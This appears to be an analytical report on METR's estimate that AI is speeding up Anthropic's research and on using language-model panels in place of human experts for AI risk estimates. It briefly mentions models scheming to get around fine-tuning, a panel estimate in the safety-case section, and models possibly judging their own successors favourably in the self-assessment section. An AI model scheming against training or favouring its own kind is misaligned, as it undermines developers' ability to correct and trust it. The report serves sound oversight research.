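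METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. It gave no probability for that range, although thezvi calls it a confidence interval.

The main published evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the index grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times.

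Brinsa explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A reader who saw only the confidence interval would therefore think the benchmarks ruled out a small acceleration.

The ratio also depends on the earlier rate. When METR included models from all developers, it found an acceleration of only 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. If Anthropic's earlier rate was about a third higher than it looks, the ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.4.

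### One jump or a lasting change

A few strong models can cause a one-time jump that looks like faster growth. Suppose an index normally rises by 10 points a year and then gains an extra 5 points at once. Six months later it has risen by 10 points instead of 5, so the rate of progress seems to have doubled. The ratio of actual to expected gains then falls to 1.5 after a year and 1.25 after two years, whereas it would have stayed at 2 if growth had really doubled.

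Outsiders faced this problem when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which was well above the earlier trend. Todd warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the result might be a fluke and that one model should barely change the estimated trend.

METR had scores for three newer internal models, which had finished training between July and October. These scores made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR explained that they also raised the estimate from the 1.7 times in Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5. Inside access helped because it added observations that nobody outside had, whereas asking more employees how fast they felt would have added little.

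Access may also have made METR's judgement less independent of Anthropic's. The two Anthropic researchers who worked most closely with the evaluators met them often, collected data, did analysis and commented on the work. If those researchers misinterpreted an internal measure, METR could have adopted the mistake. But METR controlled its own conclusions. By thezvi's account, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the evidence changed their minds.

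### How much of the acceleration came from AI

Faster AI progress doesn't by itself show that AI caused the speedup. Epoch AI found acceleration in three of four capability measures based on public data, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Human researchers could have produced this acceleration by inventing a better training method.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration, but other explanations were harder to rule out. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, according to Brinsa. METR thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026.

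The staff polls contributed little to this judgement. Employees had voted with emoji reactions on the company's Slack, and METR called the answers very weak evidence, Infobae reports. In Greenblatt's model, a true 12-fold serial labour acceleration would make AI progress almost three times as fast, which is at the top of METR's range. The interviews were more informative about how AI helps. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more. Staff also said that AI mostly assisted researchers and seldom made fully autonomous contributions.

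If the pace of progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. At the same share, the pace would have to reach 2.25 times its earlier level before AI alone accounted for a doubling. If, for illustration, METR's best guess for the total speedup were 2 and its 95th percentile were 3, the earlier formula for the exceedance probability would give a 50% chance that the pace has more than doubled, but a 32% chance that AI alone has doubled it. Since AI already helped researchers somewhat before October 2025, a comparison with no AI at all would give a higher figure.

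METR gave reasons its estimate might be too high or too low. The index uses tasks with checkable answers, so it may overstate progress on open-ended work, and Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow. But some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the index had sometimes understated gains in real-world impact. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

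### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

When a threshold is set at exactly a 2x speedup, the wording of an estimate near 2x matters. The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report stated that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the true factor could plausibly exceed 2x. METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a 1.97x speedup, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

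With a best guess of 1.97 and a 95th percentile of 3, the chance that the speedup is above 2 is about 48%. Anthropic suspected its estimate was too high, which would lower this chance, but probably not to 10%, the level at which someone who wanted to rule out the threshold might act. The public sentence was accurate about which side of 2 the best guess was on, but didn't indicate how close it was.

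METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further in a comment that thezvi quotes, saying that the threshold for dramatic acceleration seemed to have been crossed.

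### Redacted evidence and a divided team

Readers can't check most of the reasons for METR's conclusion. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the existence of the redactions and list important evidence it could not discuss. It acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

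Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable objection to publishing a research method, but a second evaluator could examine the evidence in confidence. If two teams made separate estimates from the same files, outsiders would at least learn how much the answer depended on who interpreted them.

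The German version of METR's report, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, attributes the estimate of about 2 times to "most" of the staff who worked on the project and mentions substantial uncertainty and internal disagreement. This is more informative than presenting the estimate as the view of the whole organisation. But "most" could describe a team with one dissenter or a team that was almost evenly split, and the dissenters might have favoured 1.2 times or 4. Publishing each evaluator's median and 90% interval would show how many disagreed and by how much, and need not reveal how Anthropic trains its models.

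## Language models in place of human experts

The nine experts on SaferAI's ransomware panel needed weeks to give their estimates. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz repeated the exercise with large language models (LLMs) playing the experts, an arrangement called an LLM panel. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the run took 11 minutes and cost $11. At that price, an organisation could estimate every hidden parameter in a risk model and do it again whenever a new AI system came out. However, nobody can look up the true value of a hidden parameter to check whether the estimates are accurate.

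### Five personas and a mediator

In the 2026 version of the method, one base model plays five experts. Each instance gets a persona, a short description of a professional background and a way of approaching problems. The ransomware panel has a defensive security specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. For the sea-level panel, Lorenz and Fritz described five glaciologists, including one who relies on satellite measurements and one who runs ice-sheet models.

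1. Each persona reads the same briefing and gives an estimate with reasons, without seeing the others' answers.
2. Another instance acts as mediator. It receives the answers and reasons without names, and summarises where they agree and differ without recommending a value.
3. Each persona reads the summary and revises or confirms its estimate.
4. The organisers pool the second answers. For sea level they averaged the five distributions with equal weights.

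This is close to the classical Delphi procedure, and it circulates reasons from the whole panel, as Rowe and Wright recommend. Its weak point is the panel's diversity, because the five personas share everything the base model learned in training, whereas human experts have read different things and made different mistakes. Lorenz and Fritz tested how much the personas matter by replacing the five security professionals with five identical "superforecasters". Average estimates moved by only 3.0 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

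### Tests that a good estimator must pass

Nobody can check an estimate of how many criminal groups a future AI system would attract. But anyone good at such estimates should be accurate on similar quantities with known values, and should change their answer when the evidence changes. Lorenz and Fritz therefore test LLM panels on these two conditions, and treat agreement with human panels and the quality of the reasoning as supporting evidence. An estimator that fails either condition can be rejected, but one that meets both may still be wrong about the hidden quantity.

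The accuracy test used 73 published scores of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks. With one score hidden at a time, the panel estimated it from a description of the agent and the other agents' scores and descriptions. The correlation between estimates and true scores was between 0.91 and 0.98 for GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1. The models had not simply memorised the scores. When asked to recall Cybench results without any context, they were off by 18.9 and 13.4 points on average, compared with 4.5 and 4.9 points in the accuracy test.

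The correlations fell sharply when the organisers withheld the agents' names and descriptions. This confirms that the panel had been using that information, but no estimator could have done well without it. Someone who knows only the other agents' scores can do little better than guess their average, and that average falls as the hidden score rises.

The ranges did much worse than the best guesses, containing the true score in only 39 to 80% of cases. An LLM panel can therefore be accurate enough to rank AI agents but still give poor exceedance probabilities, which depend on the width of the range.

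Convincing reasons do not guarantee accuracy either. One persona's rationale was that OpenAI's GPT-4o must be weaker than two Claude models but clearly stronger than o3-mini, and its estimate of GPT-4o's Cybench score was about 30%. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks, according to figures Murray and colleagues cite.

### Three human panels repeated

In the pilot study of malware development, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by 5.0 points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. The 5.0-point figure compares GPT-5.1 with the human group it happened to resemble. Opus 4.1's estimates differed from Group A's by 12.8 points and were mostly higher. Group A's estimates were higher than Group B's on every task, so Opus 4.1's were probably almost 30 points above Group B's.

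In the larger ransomware study, both models' estimates were close to the human medians for probabilities but not for counts. The table shows the final medians for AI that can solve the hardest benchmark task. The last column is the product of the other two, as a rough guide.

| Panel | Criminal groups | Attempts per group per year | Attempts per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without AI | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
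| Human experts | 30 | 400 | 12,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 310 | 8,400 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 175 | 900 | 157,500 |

Both models' explanations included the same kinds of constraints on the number of groups, such as law enforcement, a saturated market and the limited capacity of the organisations that supply ransomware. With these constraints, GPT-5.1 estimated that the number would be less than three times the baseline, and Opus 4.1 estimated almost eighteen times. The explanations don't show which estimate is closer to the truth, or even why the two differ.

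The sea-level comparison is harder to interpret, because both models' training data may have included the 2019 results. For 2050 on the 5 °C path, both models gave a median of about 65 mm, roughly half the human panel's 120 mm. Lorenz and Fritz describe the models as tracking the humans in the near term, but this overstates the agreement. For 2300, the two models' estimates differed by a factor of 2.6.

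They also used this study to test how GPT-5.1 responds to new evidence, by giving it measurements made after 2018. In these measurements, each ice sheet was within 0.2 mm of its earlier trend, and the margins of error were larger than the deviations. GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11 to 28%, and its figure for 2300 on the 5 °C path fell from 1,178 to 941 mm. Lower estimates make sense if the earlier ones had assumed faster melting. But a drop of about 240 mm is a large response to a few years that stayed close to the earlier trend, and the test has no criterion for judging whether a response is too large.

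### The ransom question

In one case, the models' reasoning did reveal a fault, which was an ambiguous question. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who pay give $550,000 on average. The question about the ransom that followed could refer to the average payment among victims who pay or the average over all successful attacks ($165,000, which is 30% of $550,000). The human experts had answered with the first meaning, but four of the five personas in each LLM panel started from the second.

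The GPT-5.1 personas included the calculation in their published reasons. The Opus 4.1 personas mentioned only "modest increases" in theirs, and the $165,000 figure appeared only in the longer reasoning that the model produces before its answer. Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question and ran it again. These are the first-round medians, in thousands of dollars.

| Panel | AI that solves the easiest task | AI that solves the hardest task |
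|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, original wording | 180 | 220 |
| GPT-5.1, clear wording | 575 | 700 |
| Opus 4.1, original wording | 175 | 575 |
| Opus 4.1, clear wording | 575 | 1,000 |
| Human experts | 550 | 750 |

The mediator made the problem worse in the Opus 4.1 panel. Its summary mentioned that one expert's estimate was notably higher than the rest. That expert was the only persona using the intended meaning, and it cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 because it was an outlier. The equivalent persona in the GPT-5.1 panel kept its estimate and explained that the others were probably mixing the size of the ransom with the chance of payment. Dalkey's "pull of the median" evidently affects language models too, and it can make a panel lose its only correct interpretation.

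### Why the answers lie so close together

The spread of a panel's answers is at best a rough guide to its uncertainty, and a particularly poor one for an LLM panel. In the ransomware study, different personas on the same base model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task in the first round and 0.5 after mediation. The same persona on two different base models differed by 4.8 points before mediation and 4.4 after. An organiser who ran only one model would see a final spread about a ninth as large as the difference between models.

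Human panels also converge, but less than panels of language-model personas. By Lorenz and Fritz's measure of dispersion, the human experts kept about three-quarters of their initial disagreement, while the Opus 4.1 personas kept less than two-fifths. The GPT-5.1 personas hardly disagreed at the start. Lorenz and Fritz recommend using the first-round spread and the disagreement between base models as signals of uncertainty. These are better signals than the final spread, but they don't reflect errors that all the base models share.

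Asking a single model for a range has a similar problem. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models to estimate 400 statistics on health, personality and jobs, with a 95% interval for each. The intervals contained the true value 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. Larger models did better, but more reasoning before the answer did not consistently improve the results.

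Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, found that asking models for a higher confidence level hardly widened their ranges. GPT-4o-mini's 90% intervals contained the true value 63% of the time, and its 99% intervals 64%. They suggest that a model behaves as if each answer draws on only a slice of its probability distribution, with the slice changing from one answer to the next, so its intervals leave out the tails. If that is right, asking the same question many times and combining the lower and upper bounds should recover some of the missing width. They tested small models that are now dated, though Hobor and colleagues found the same fault in much stronger ones.

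### SaferAI's simulated experts

SaferAI relied on simulated experts for eight of its nine cyberattack scenarios, so these experts' narrow ranges affected most of its results. Murray and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five personas and ran only one round of estimates, because a second round had not noticeably improved them in early trials. One human expert then checked all the values for plausibility.

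On the ransomware scenario, where a comparison was possible, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of counts and costs were up to 70% lower, and estimates of total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Lorenz and Fritz's Opus 4.1 panel erred in the opposite direction on the same scenario, estimating nearly six times as many groups as the human panel. The two simulated panels used different Anthropic models and different prompts. Because their errors ran in opposite directions, a user can't correct an LLM panel by assuming that such panels always give low estimates.

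The human experts were also more uncertain about more capable AI, as expected, since nobody had seen such systems. The simulated experts' uncertainty did not follow this pattern, though it was lowest for the AI of the time. The simulated experts sometimes estimated a smaller effect for a more capable system than for a weaker one, even though the more capable system could by definition do everything the weaker one could.

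Narrow ranges can even make AI appear to reduce risk. In the espionage scenario and the one about ransomware against large companies, the estimated damage was lower with the AI of 2025 than without AI. Part of the reason was that the simulated experts expected AI tools to get in the attackers' way. But Murray and colleagues also found that they had replaced wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones. The earlier baseline for the number of ransomware groups shows what this does. Its most likely value is 10, and a curve from 0 to 69 gives a mean of about 18. Suppose a simulated expert raises the most likely value to 11 but gives a curve from 7 to 16. The mean is then

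$$\frac{7 + 4 \times 11 + 16}{6} \approx 11$$

The expert thinks AI will attract more groups, but the expected number falls by almost 40%, entirely because the upper tail of the distribution is lost.

### Confidence in safety cases

A developer can also use an LLM panel to decide how far to trust its safety case, the argument that its system is safe. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to play 50 experts in 40 roles. These simulated experts answered for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their answers fell below 10 points.

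The panel put the probability that developers have an incentive not to shut down a dangerous system at 67%, plus or minus 6, and the probability that models scheme to get around fine-tuning at 19%, plus or minus 5. These margins are the standard deviation over ten runs of the same procedure, so they measure how consistent the estimates are, not how accurate.

The organisers also directly control how much the answers vary. Barrett and colleagues chose a high temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, because the answers at zero were too similar to be useful. They count this control as an advantage because it makes the procedure reproducible. But if the organisers can widen or narrow the disagreement with a setting, it can't measure how much anyone knows. The pooling rule has a related weakness, since it gives more weight to experts whose answers change least between rounds,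 whether or not those answers are right.

They first tried the procedure on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had since been settled, and report that it was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters. But good calibration doesn't make forecasts useful. If 35 of the 100 events happened, a panel that answered 35% every time would be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. Encouragingly, the panel was wrong more often on questions where it disagreed more, although this could have been chance (p = 0.053).

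A safety case requires far more precision than any of these tests have shown. Barrett and colleagues calculate that an argument with seven independent parts needs 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% overall, because 0.993^7 is about 0.95. GPT-5.1's average error on the hidden Cybench scores was 4.5 points. Lowering the confidence in every part by that much, from 99.3% to 94.8%, would reduce overall confidence to 69%.

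### Wider ranges and more models

The overconfidence can be corrected where the truth is known for similar questions. Hobor and colleagues used a method called conformal prediction. For each calibration question, they divided the distance between the model's best guess and the truth by the width of its range. They then found the value $q$ that about 95% of these ratios stayed below. For a new question with best guess $m$ and a range from $l$ to $u$, the corrected range is

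$$m \pm q\,(u - l)$$

If $q$ is 2 and the model gives a best guess of 40% with a range from 35 to 45%, the corrected range runs from 20 to 60%. After the correction, most of the models' ranges contained the true value close to 95% of the time. The guarantee holds only if the new question is interchangeable with the calibration questions, as if drawn from the same shuffled pile. A hidden health statistic can meet that condition, but the number of criminal groups using an AI system that doesn't exist can't, so the correct width for that estimate remains unknown.

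Models from different companies make strongly correlated errors, so consulting several of them does not give independent opinions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 settled forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. By the earlier formula for correlated raters, the average of the three would have 85% of the error variance of a single model. These figures probably overstate the problem, because Spiro defines error as the forecast minus the outcome (0 or 1), and all three models face the same outcomes. Two people who independently answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors by this measure.

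Other tests without that flaw had similar results. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to have more similar errors, even when they come from different providers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Models from different families don't necessarily make independent errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model's errors resembled those of a large Qwen model more than the errors of two Qwen models resembled each other.

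Adding more models can still help if the organisers choose accurate ones that make different errors. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, found that such combinations forecast best. xAI's Grok 4 contributed more than its own accuracy would suggest because its forecasts were less like the others'. Finding such a combination requires questions with known answers, and it remains unclear whether the models' errors would also differ on undisclosed or unobservable quantities.

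### From benchmark scores to criminal groups

GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 passed the accuracy test almost equally well, with Brier scores (a measure of squared error on which lower is better) of 0.129 and 0.128 over all the hidden benchmark results. Yet their estimates of the number of criminal groups differed by a factor of 6.5, so at least one of them must be far from the truth, and the test can't show which. If a rule took effect at 50 groups, one panel's estimates would be well below the threshold and the other's well above it, and each panel would look nearly unanimous.

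The two tasks call for different knowledge. A panel estimating a hidden benchmark score has a list of similar agents with known scores and must place one more among them. A panel estimating the number of groups has a single baseline figure and must judge how criminals respond to money, competition and the police. Even the human experts had trouble with this judgement. In a reply to comments on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a member of the SaferAI team wrote that some experts had found a benchmark task irrelevant to the attack step they had to estimate. The team member added that the reliance on two benchmarks was probably the method's main limitation.

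A harder test would use checkable questions that are more like the real one. Organisers could hide all agents above a certain score at once, instead of one agent at a time, so that the panel has to extrapolate. They could also ask how many criminals took up an earlier tool, such as ransomware sold as a service, using a model trained before the tool spread and giving it only information from before then. If GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 differed as much on that question as on the real one, the known answer would give some reason to prefer one of them.

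### When a model scores its own kind

SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to estimate the danger from AI as capable as the best systems of October 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was itself the best of those systems on Cybench. A developer could go further and ask its newest model whether the next one is safe to release. The company would then be using evidence from one of its models to decide whether to release a closely related model that it also trained.

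The low estimates in SaferAI's study aren't evidence that the model is biased in its own favour, because another Claude model gave very high ones. But there are reasons to expect some bias, even if the model has no motive to favour itself. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares a model's confidence in the same answer when the prompt presents it as the model's own and when it presents it as the user's. A model may also share blind spots with a successor it assesses, if the two were trained on similar data.

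The developer's own motives are a more familiar problem. Barrett and colleagues warn that people who write a safety case for their own system are arguing towards a conclusion, and recommend bringing in outside challengers to look for flaws. An LLM panel doesn't remove this problem, because someone still chooses the model, the temperature and the wording, and it may make the problem worse. At $11 a run, a developer could try fifty versions and publish the most reassuring. Outsiders could guard against this by requiring the developer to commit to the prompts and models in advance and publish every run.

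A regulator could also test for favouritism directly by giving the panel the same description of a system several times, changing only the developer's name. If the answers differ, the size of the difference shows how much the name affected them. Another test could check whether a model overestimates the hidden benchmark scores of agents from its own family.

### A cheap check on human panels

LLM panels are much easier to justify for testing an elicitation than for replacing the experts. For example, SaferAI could have used a trial run, for a few dollars, to discover before the workshop that the ransom question had two meanings, and the nine participants would have received a clearer question. Organisers could also run the same questions in a different order, with and without discussion, or with a different baseline, to see which choices change the answers. With human experts, each variation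 would require a new panel.

Once the experts have answered, a large gap between their estimates and the models' is a reason to recheck the experts' estimates. An automatic comparison would have flagged the SaferAI expert who apparently overlooked the baseline, in time to ask about it. The gap doesn't justify moving the expert's estimate towards the model's, since the expert may have information that the model lacks.

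*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 specialists. Participants said that useful estimates require people who understand both AI and the field at risk, and that few people do. Some distrusted experts simulated by language models because little evidence supports them, but there was also a strong desire to find out whether they could work. Four of the paper's authors are from SaferAI, which has an interest in the method.

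If organisers use both human and model panels, the humans should answer first, because an expert who has seen a model's estimate is no longer an independent check on it. Spiro looked for this influence among Metaculus forecasters after ChatGPT launched and found no effect beyond a general movement towards the truth. But the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, and experienced forecasters are among the people least likely to copy a chatbot.
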